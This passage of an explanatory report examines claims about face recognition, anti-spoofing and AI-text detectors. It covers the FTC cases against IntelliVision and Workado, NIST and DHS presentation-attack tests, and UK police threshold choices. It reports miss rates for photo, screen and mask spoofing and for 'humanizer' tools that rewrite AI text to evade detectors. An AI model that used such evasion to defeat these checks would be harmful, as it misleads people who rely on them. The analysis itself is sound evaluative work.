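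IntelliVision could not have avoided the case by withdrawing its advertisements, because stopping a campaign voluntarily is no defence, according to a 2019 outline of advertising law published by the New York Intellectual Property Law Association. The FTC has since applied the substantiation rule to Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text.

### What "unbiased" means

The charge about bias raised a harder question than the others, because people disagree about what bias is. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), one of the five commissioners, supported the charge but did not want the FTC to settle on a definition. He wrote that bias could be judged by whether error rates are equal across groups. Other definitions might consider whether the developers intended to discriminate, or how hard they worked to avoid artificial differences during training.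 They might also consider whether the remaining differences reflect something real, or a limitation that would be impossible or too expensive to remove.

Ferguson argued that IntelliVision needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of "bias" because it chose the word and did not explain what it meant. His argument for holding the company liable therefore does not depend on which definition is best. A reasonable customer could take "zero gender or racial bias" to mean equal rates of false positives and false negatives. IntelliVision's rates were not equal, so the claim was false or unsupported on at least one reasonable reading. Ferguson cited two FTC policy statements from 1984. One makes a seller liable when an advertisement has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false. The other limits the FTC to challenging reasonable interpretations.

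A face recognition product can make one kind of error equally often for men and women, but another kind more often for one sex. In an invented example, a home panel wrongly rejects 1% of male owners and 1% of female owners, but accepts one in 100,000 male strangers at a man's home and one in 10,000 female strangers at a woman's. The panel locks out men and women equally often, but it is ten times as likely to let a female stranger into a woman's home as a male stranger into a man's. The manufacturer could set a higher threshold for women to even out the false matches, but the panel would then lock more women out. A seller who says only that the product has no bias has not told the customer which of these errors it compared.

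The law did not require IntelliVision to promise zero bias. It could have published its error rates for each group, or claimed only that it had trained the software on people of many ethnicities, if that was true. These options answer the objection that almost no vendor could meet Ferguson's standard, since exact equality on both kinds of error is very unlikely.

A better objection to the FTC's judgment of what is reasonable is that Ferguson offered no survey of how customers understood the phrase. IntelliVision sold mainly to manufacturers and system integrators, who may understand it differently from homeowners. In this case that probably helps the FTC, because technical buyers are especially likely to think of bias as a difference in error rates.

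There is little evidence about how large the differences were. In its complaint, the FTC says that error rates differed by region of birth and sex but gives no numbers. Ferguson goes further than the complaint, calling the differences substantial and describing them as racial. Even a modest difference would matter, though, for a claim of "zero" bias.

### Independent tests of anti-spoofing software

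IntelliVision claimed that no photo or video could fool its software, and government tests give some idea of how plausible that was. Specialists call an attempt to deceive a camera with a photo, screen or mask a presentation attack. Software that checks for these attacks can be active, prompting the user to blink or turn their head, or passive, analyzing only the image.

Anti-spoofing software, like face matching software, can err in two ways: it can miss an attack or reject a genuine user. A claim that it stops every attack therefore means little unless the vendor also reports the share of genuine users it rejects.

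In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers at NIST. They used sequestered images of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine faces. The attacks were of nine publicly documented types. NIST measured the share of attacks each algorithm missed when it rejected 1% of genuine images.

Photos and screens, the attacks in IntelliVision's claim, were among the easiest to detect. Four algorithms missed none of them when the attacker was trying to impersonate someone. On a harder version of the same attack, the best algorithm missed 0.5%. On two types of attack that NIST did not name, the best algorithms missed 7% and 13%. To cut the 13% miss rate to 1%, the best algorithm would have had to reject 20% of genuine images.

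A perfect score would not prove that a photo can never fool the software. NIST used 1,417 images of the easier photo and screen attacks. Under the statistical rule for tests that find no errors, software that caught all of them could still miss up to about 1 in 470 such attacks. Attackers can also invent new methods.

Ngan said that in NIST's tests some developers' algorithms could catch two or three types of attack but "none caught them all", according to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*. The outlet was more optimistic in *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, writing that the best software was good enough to give businesses confidence that they were catching most attempts. Both descriptions fit the data, because a business could expect good protection against common attacks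 if it picked one of the best products, but not if it picked at random.

NIST's test covered only passive software and stored images. In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested six active and 15 passive complete systems with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. On attacks with screens and printouts, the median system missed 2% and the worst missed 88%.

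Genuine users often had trouble with active systems. The median active system accepted them 85% of the time and the worst 41%, while the median passive system accepted them every time. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over.

DHS does not name the vendors in its results, but vendors can identify themselves, and those that did well have a reason to. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports ID R&D's announcement that its passive system detected every attack and was easy enough to use on several devices. *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that IDEMIA also announced a perfect detection score. Both claims are consistent with the published results. The maker of the system that missed 88% has no reason to identify itself, so a customer who reads only vendors' announcements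 will get too favourable a picture of the market.

Ordinary changes in lighting can make a system reject more genuine users than its vendor intended. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems for DHS on photos that 634 volunteers took with three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. On average, the systems rejected 4% in office light with a staff member helping, 8% when an app took the picture automatically, and 14% in low light.

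A few bad systems account for much of this. The median rejection rates were 0%, 2% and 4%, so in office light most systems did as well as their vendors intended. But one system that rejected almost nobody in office light rejected 66% of users in low light on one phone. Only one of the nine stayed below 3% on every phone in all three settings. A home security panel may well hang in a dim hallway, where a vendor's figure from a bright office could be a poor guide to its performance.

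DHS published results from a newer round in March 2026. Of 12 passive systems, only Paravision's met the required standard for stopping attacks. It missed 1.7% of them and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. IDEMIA's active system met all the standards but missed 3.3% of attacks. The company had reported a perfect score in 2024, but the two rounds may have used different attacks or product versions, so this does not show that its software got worse.

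Paravision (2026) correctly said that it had the only passive system to meet every DHS standard. It also claimed better security than the best active system. Its system was more secure than IDEMIA's active system, but not more secure than Identy.io's, which let no attacks through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Identy.io's system rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% that DHS allowed.

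## The UK police database and the version that was tested

British police look for unknown suspects in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer uploads a still from a CCTV camera, a phone or a doorbell, and the software returns the custody photographs that most resemble it. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because the search happens after the event. In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, which was then about five years old.

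In this case the public claims about accuracy came mostly from the customer, the Home Office, whereas IntelliVision had advertised its own. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the Home Office upgraded the search algorithm in 2021 and that its tests the next year found a sevenfold increase in correct matches. That could mean a rise from 2% to 14% of searches or from 10% to 70%, so it can't be compared with a laboratory's percentage. The same tests found more false positives for women than for men. Neither this investigation nor Biometric Update's coverage of the laboratory's test quotes an accuracy rate that Cognitec had advertised for version 5.5.

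When the Home Office released the test, it wrote in its *Summary* (2025) that, at the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database. It also acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some demographic groups, but only "in a limited set of circumstances".

### What the laboratory measured

The test, published as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 volunteers. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and the youngest were police cadets. The Metropolitan Police had collected the pictures in 2022 for the earlier test of NEC's software. It also supplied the database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, which had equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people.

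The laboratory measured the true positive identification rate (TPIR) with 3,513 searches for volunteers whose custody-style photograph was in the database, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) with 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photograph it had left out.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
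| None | 99.91% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It put the right person second in two more and could not process the remaining photograph. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, so this near-perfect score does not show that the software avoids returning people who merely resemble the suspect. At a threshold of 0.9, it returned no wrong people but missed about one in twelve of the people it should have found.

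Results also differed between groups at the stricter setting. At 0.9 the software found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers, and only 83.0% of Black men. Investigators lose a lead when the software misses a match, but a false positive can make a suspect of somebody whose only connection with the crime is an old custody photograph.

These results come from good photographs. The faces were in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook most blurred pictures. Lighting and backgrounds varied, and volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses, but no picture was a grainy still from a ceiling camera. Police often have worse images. Biometric Update reports that a review of Scottish policing found a "sizeable portion" of images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition.

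The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test. If each comparison were independent, an FPIR of 2.7% against 180,000 photographs would become about 94% against 19 million. Not every algorithm's error rate grows that way, but a police search at the same threshold probably returns a wrong face more often than the test searches did.

The mix of people in the police database also differs from the mix in the test. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, White men make up about 69% of the six groups it studied and Black women about 1%. In a database with that mix, a photograph of a White man would be compared with far more potential lookalikes than it was in the test. The laboratory's rates therefore show how the algorithm performs on each group under equal conditions, but they cannot show how often police searches go wrong for each group.

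### The single search behind the 0.04%

Wilding and Boffey reported that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women at certain settings. The figure comes from the 0.8 threshold, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. For Black and White people overall, the rates were 5.5% and 0.04%, a ratio of about 138.

The lower rates are based on very few errors. Of the 401 volunteers, 168 were White, so about 1,640 of the 3,914 searches used a White volunteer's photograph, and 0.04% of 1,640 is less than one search. The laboratory also gives a standard error of 0.04% for this rate. A standard error equal to the rate would be expected if a single volunteer accounted for every error in the group. The 0.04% therefore almost certainly represents one search, using one White woman's photograph.

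A second error among the White volunteers would have halved the ratio to about 69, and no errors would have made it infinite. If the searches were independent, one error in 1,640 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.0015% to 0.34%. With the Black rate held at 5.5%, the ratio could range from 16 to more than 3,000.

About 60 of roughly 1,080 searches for Black volunteers returned a wrong person, compared with one of 1,640 for White volunteers, and the laboratory found the difference statistically significant. Nearly all of the 60 searches were for women. The standard error for Black women is about twice what independent searches would produce, which suggests that some women's photographs repeatedly produced false matches while others produced none.

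The ratio also shrinks at lower thresholds, where there are more errors. Black volunteers had about ten times the false positive rate of White volunteers at a threshold of 0.75, and about four times at 0.7. But the gap grew from 5 percentage points to 21 and then to 39 as the threshold fell, so a force that lowered its threshold could report a smaller ratio while wrongly listing many more people.

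The rate also varied by age. At 0.8 it was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger groups. The trade press wrongly reported higher error rates for older people.

A false match in this kind of search harms the person in the database, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the uploaded photograph. The laboratory therefore recalculated its results as if each group's share of uploaded photographs matched its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women then made up about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the people wrongly ranked first. White men made up about 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those wrongly ranked first. The laboratory noted that whom police choose to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

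### What "over 99%" implies

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's police forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office's own claim suggests it was about 0.8 or lower, because TPIR reaches 99% only in that range in the laboratory's results. Police did apply some threshold, since many of their searches returned no match.

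If the claim of "over 99%" is right, police were using a setting at which the test found large differences in false positive rates between groups. The rates at 0.8 were higher for women, Black and Asian people, and everyone under 42, who together are most of the population, so "a limited set of circumstances" is a poor description. The Home Office also left out that its percentage came from good photographs and a much smaller database.

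The Home Office's main defence was that people check the results. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match, and police must find other evidence before they act. If these checks always happened, a long list with some wrong faces would do little harm. But the laboratory tested only the algorithm and explicitly excluded the effect of human review.

### Newer versions that police did not have

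Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and was selling version 5.9 by the time of the report, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Elke Oberg, the company's marketing manager, replied that several upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias". Cognitec had also replaced the component that finds a face in a picture. In her published remarks, Oberg did not dispute the laboratory's measurements.

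NIST's results support her on the direction of change. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in an algorithm from 2018 to 0.5% in one from 2024. Because the 2018 algorithm is older than version 5.5, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came after that version. Oberg also placed the 2024 algorithm between versions 5.5 and 5.9 in accuracy and bias, so the 0.5% figure is not a measurement of version 5.9, though it would be surprising if the newest version were worse.

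The laboratory was right to test the old version because police were using it. The Home Office had not installed the upgrade, so it did not benefit people whose custody photographs were in the database in 2025. A buyer assessing whether Cognitec was a good supplier that year would have needed a different test.

The Home Office's public account does not make clear why it kept version 5.5. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary announcement, notes that attempts to modernise the database were abandoned for failing to meet acceptable "time, cost and quality standards", which may have made a simple upgrade harder. Police in New South Wales, Australia, also ran old software. In 2025 they stopped using a Cognitec algorithm that they had licensed in 2011 and never updated.

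### Why forces wanted the lower threshold

Police chiefs knew of the bias more than a year before the public did. The Home Office commissioned the testing in the winter of 2023. In September 2024, chiefs learned that the software made more false matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the differences were much smaller. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

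According to council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At about 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced little of use. The stricter setting, which the investigation describes as a "more accurate version", was the same software with a different threshold, and it would also have missed more of the people police were looking for.

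The forces had a reasonable argument, because an officer checking the list can discard a wrong candidate, but nobody can check a candidate the software never returned. The loss of correct matches may also have been greater than the test suggests. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered TPIR by about seven percentage points on the laboratory's good photographs, but poor photographs often give correct matches lower scores, so a high threshold can remove many of those matches.

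The published figures don't show whether the forces were right, because a "potential match" may be the right person or the wrong one. In 100 searches, 56 would return a result at the low threshold and 14 at the high one. Suppose 20 of the 56 results include the right person, and 12 of the 14 do. The higher threshold then loses 8 good leads and avoids 34 bad ones. If the numbers are instead 45 and 13, it loses 32 good leads and avoids 10 bad ones. Most people would keep the higher threshold in the first invented case and might lower it in the second. Forces would have had to record how each match turned out to know which case was closer to their own.

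Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that wrong matches use up police time. A count of leads does not show how much time is lost this way.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. In spring 2025, the police inspectorate had publicly urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. It wanted every force to search available databases before closing an investigation.

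As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said this was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT. The absence of reports was weak evidence of safety, since nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. In January 2026 police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that implicated the technology, according to a briefing by POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

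### The replacement and its perfect score

The Home Office responded to the bias by buying a different algorithm, from IDEMIA. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers' photographs and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on IDEMIA's scale, it also returned nobody in the 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database.

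Such a result is possible because the scores for correct matches and wrong people did not overlap. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest for a wrong person was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores would have produced no errors in the test for any group.

Outside that range, differences between groups returned, though they were smaller than Cognitec's. When IDEMIA's threshold was set so that 2.0% of all searches for absent people returned somebody, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. The laboratory did not find IDEMIA's differences between groups at that setting statistically significant. Cognitec's software, at an overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, IDEMIA's algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference.

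A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". This is true only at suitable settings, a condition the ministry included in its written summary. Police may not be able to use such a setting. Poor photographs would lower some scores for correct matches, and a database 100 times larger would probably contain closer lookalikes with higher scores. Either change would narrow the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 and could close it.

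The test was also too easy to show how far ahead the new algorithm was. Without a threshold, Cognitec's old software had already ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches, which left almost no room for improvement on that measure. The true false positive rate could still be above zero, even though 3,914 searches produced no false positives. The comparison shows that IDEMIA's algorithm tells people apart in good photographs much better than Cognitec's did. Choosing a threshold for police work would require a trial on real CCTV stills.

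### The 2026 inspection

The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operational use early in 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used retrospective searches. In November 2026, the inspectors reported that the algorithm that forces were using was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The finding suggests that the forces they inspected were still using the Cognitec software.

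The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human checks the Home Office had relied on. Some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied on a match. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which the laboratory's test did not include. The findings show that police could not count on the checks to catch every false match, but they do not show how often the checks failed.

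The number of searches police made rose from 252,798 in 2024, by POST's count, to 291,341 in the year to March 2026. The later figure comes from a summary of the inspectors' figures by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. According to the same summary, 74% of those searches returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% recorded before the brief change of threshold in 2024. The two percentages may not count matches in the same way, but they show no sign that police had returned to the stricter setting.

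Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, responded that the police remained committed to "ethical, proportionate and responsible use" of the technology. He welcomed the inspectors' acknowledgement of its possibilities.

The government has promised legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposed an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked who would judge whether each technology works well enough and how national technical standards would emerge.

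## Workado's 98 percent claim and tests of AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Teachers run them on essays, publishers on submissions and marketers on their own copy. Like face recognition software, a detector compares a score with a threshold. A false positive is human writing flagged as AI, and a miss is AI writing that passes as human. Detectors are trained on examples, so they may do much worse on text that does not resemble those examples.

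Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98.3% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC accused it of deceptive advertising, and the company settled. Workado sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy, but the 98.3% figure applied to research abstracts.

### Where the 98.3% came from

Workado neither built nor trained the model behind its detector, according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. It used a free model that two Norwegian undergraduates, Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, had made for a thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They started with RoBERTa, an open language model, and trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

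The students published their results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Their summary lists the model's accuracy as 98.2% on abstracts like those it was trained on. Workado claimed 98.3%, but that figure appears in the summary only as a different measure for a different model, so its source is unclear. The FTC alleges that Workado relied solely on the students' results for academic text.

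By October 2023 Workado was advertising the 98.3% figure for text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also claimed that the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The students had trained it only on abstracts and ChatGPT's imitations of them. They also offered models trained on Wikipedia introductions, alone or mixed with abstracts, which would have fit Workado's description better.

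The students had also tested the academic model on other kinds of text and put the results online.

| Text in the students' tests | Accuracy | AI-written text detected |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Non-academic text | 74.5% at best | 53.2% |

An accuracy of 74.5% means about 15 times as many mistakes as 98.3%. If both figures for non-academic text came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI passages, accuracy would be the average of the two success rates:

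74.5% = (53.2% + human text rightly recognised) ÷ 2

The model would then have recognised 95.8% of human text and wrongly flagged 4.2%. This assumes that the 53.2% came from the same test as the 74.5%, which the FTC calls the students' best result, but the FTC does not say that it did. If only 30% of the passages had been AI-written, the model would have recognised about 84% of human text.

The same arithmetic gives a false positive rate of about 3.3% on research abstracts. If the assumption holds, the model was almost equally accurate on human writing in both settings, and nearly all the extra errors were AI passages it missed. It had probably learned patterns in ChatGPT's abstracts that do not always appear in other AI-written text.

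### The misnamed 53%

When it announced the settlement, the FTC wrote that "independent testing" had found an "accuracy rate" of just 53% on general-purpose content. Its own complaint contradicts both descriptions. The 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model detected, and the model's own developers measured it. The mistake may have started with the complaint's phrase "independent developers", which described students who were independent of Workado but had built the model they tested. *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*, in the trade publication CyberScoop, correctly reported the number as a detection rate.

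An FTC official also said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin would flag half of all human writing as AI, whereas the students' model probably flagged far less. The comparison does work for one group of customers, marketers who knew their text was AI-written and wanted to see whether a detector would flag it. Workado offered them a way to rewrite flagged text as "undetectable AI content". Because the detector missed nearly half of AI text, passing it would have been little evidence that the text could pass a better one.

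None of this substantiates Workado's claim, because the company needed evidence for the text its customers actually submitted, and the FTC alleges that it had run no such test. The settlement bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The company did not formally admit wrongdoing, but it had to send customers a letter, drafted by the FTC, stating that it had stopped making the claims.

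The privacy group EPIC (2025) asked the FTC to require independent testing before Workado made any further claims. The FTC approved the order 3–0 in August 2025, but the terms it announced do not require independent testing. Workado, like IntelliVision, may therefore rely on its own tests.

### The University of Chicago test

Other detectors may be accurate despite Workado's failure. Brian Jabarian, a researcher at the University of Chicago's business school, said in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that every detector website he visited claimed 99% success. He said only a benchmark could show which claims were true.

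In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The researchers then tested three commercial detectors and an older free one. They declared no conflicts of interest.

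The main results use, for each detector, the threshold that best separated the human and AI passages in each genre. With those thresholds, Pangram flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI passages. But this method makes all the detectors look more accurate than they would be in practice, because a university cannot tune a threshold on essays whose authorship it does not know.

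Jabarian and Imas also published results at fixed thresholds. The table shows their results at a threshold of 0.5, with misses averaged over the four language models and accuracy calculated for equal numbers of human and AI passages.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.9% | 99.0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 1.4% | 99.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 18.7% | 90.6% |
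| Free RoBERTa detector | 95.0% | 1.1% | 51.9% |

Pangram and GPTZero were equally accurate, but a university would have good reason to prefer Pangram because it did not flag any human-written text as AI. Originality.ai's result depended heavily on the threshold. With tuned thresholds, it missed fewer than 5% of AI passages in every genre.

The free detector shares a base model with Workado's but was trained differently. OpenAI trained it on output from GPT-2, a much older language model. At this threshold it labeled nearly every text as AI-written, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it can tell AI text from human text. The model in the Norwegian students' tests had the opposite problem, missing AI text that did not resemble its training examples.

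Pangram's *AI Detector* page advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" and "3rd-Party Verified". The Chicago results support the accuracy claim for human writing. Overall accuracy, which also counts missed AI passages as errors, was about 99.9% with the tuned thresholds and 99.0% at a threshold of 0.5. The 0.5 threshold produced about ten times as many mistakes, nearly all of them missed AI passages.

On another page, Pangram quotes the study's sentence "Pangram dominates the other detectors across all thresholds". In the study, that sentence refers only to false positives. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero missed fewer passages from three of the four language models than Pangram did.

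### Later tests on human writing

Pangram's false positive rate was also low in later tests. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established authors, all written before ChatGPT was released. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, included a check on 200 human texts from the public benchmark RAID.

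| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Across these tests, Pangram produced no false positives on 2,993 human-written texts. By the statistical rule of three, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. That limit is rough because the tests used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of text, and detector companies may have trained on a public benchmark such as RAID.

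Originality.ai's false positive rate can depend heavily on the kind of writing. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of its 19 errors were on fiction, where it flagged about 10% of passages. Jabarian and Imas had found a false positive rate of 0.25% on excerpts from old novels, but they had tuned the threshold for novels, while Epoch AI used the detector's default verdict on short fiction.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as an accusation. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on university application essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false positive rates for the "AI" label. GPTZero's rate was about ten times as high when "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts were included, and Pangram's rose sharply when "mixed" labels were included.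 A vendor can therefore truthfully quote a lower rate than a university would see if it acted on the broader set of labels.

Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, reports a counterexample in which Pangram classified 44% of Herman Melville's 1851 novel as AI-written. This is one consultant's test of one famous book, split into blocks, and it is hard to reconcile with the Chicago study, where Pangram flagged none of 1,000 excerpts from novels published before 2000. Still, a low average error rate does not rule out a large error on a particular document.

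Karr and colleagues also tested 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of the abstracts were probably written with help from AI, so nobody knows how many flags were wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. The results therefore don't show that vendors' claims of false positive rates below 1% are wrong, although the researchers call the results inconsistent with those claims.

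Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, but none from 2013 to 2015 in any field. The gap is more likely to come from theologians using AI more than from the software misclassifying theological prose. If it were misclassifying that prose, it should have flagged some of the older abstracts too, though academic style may also have changed since then.

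### Imitated, disguised and edited text

Detectors are much less reliable when somebody tries to make AI text look human. Epoch AI gave three leading language models five passages by a particular author and asked them to write a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors caught almost everything the same models wrote on matching topics from simple prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog.

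Scientific writing was the hardest to judge. The three detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Google's Gemini wrote. A detector's score on text from simple prompts can therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects text that a careful user has produced. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with Wikipedia. Most benchmarks use whole articles written by a model, whereas editors often ask a model for something narrower, such as a summary, which tends to look more like human writing.

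Students can also buy "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. The results differ greatly from one humanizer to another.

| Test and rewriting tool | Pangram missed | GPTZero missed | Originality.ai missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, StealthGPT | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |
| Karr and colleagues, Undetectable AI | 97–99% | 96% | Not tested |

The ranges in the first row cover different genres and language models, and those in the second cover older and recent abstracts. Jabarian and Imas concluded that Pangram was robust to humanizers, but they tested only one, which it withstood. A year later, a different humanizer defeated it almost completely. The two studies also used different texts and versions of Pangram, so the choice of humanizer may not explain the whole difference. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their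 scientific meaning. If the rewriting garbled the text, a student might have gained little by submitting it.

Standard paraphrasing lowers detection rates less than a paraphraser's "humanize" mode does. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested detectors on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek. After standard paraphrasing, GPTZero detected 82% of the text and Copyleaks detected 81%. After paraphrasing in "humanize" mode, GPTZero detected 52% and Copyleaks detected 71%.

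What counts as an error is less clear when people use AI to improve text they wrote themselves. Karr and colleagues asked a Gemini model to make human abstracts "sound better and more human-like". After this editing, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. A university that bans such help would consider these flags correct, but a student whose university allows it would consider them false accusations.

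Karr and colleagues use the edits to represent permitted assistance, but their instructions allowed the model to rewrite whole sentences, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. They also reduced each detector's answer to a single score, although Pangram has separate categories for light and moderate AI assistance and GPTZero has one for mixed text. The experiment therefore does not show how often those categories would have described the edited abstracts correctly.

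### Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin

In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or 1 in 25,000. No independent test described here is large enough to confirm this. A tester would need to check about 75,000 human-written essays without a false positive to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Pangram compares its figure with a rate of 0.51% from Turnitin, whose software many universities use. At those rates, Pangram would falsely flag 4 of 100,000 human-written papers and Turnitin about 500. But each company measured its own product on its own essays, so the comparison is much weaker than a test of both on the same texts.

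GPTZero has advertised an average accuracy of 99.76% and a false positive rate of 0.08%, according to Karr and colleagues' list of vendors' claims. At that rate, the Chicago test should have produced one or two false positives, but it produced about 14. The Chicago researchers probably tested an earlier version than the one advertised. GPTZero's clean results in 2026 are consistent with an improvement, though 495 passages are too few to establish a rate of 0.08%.

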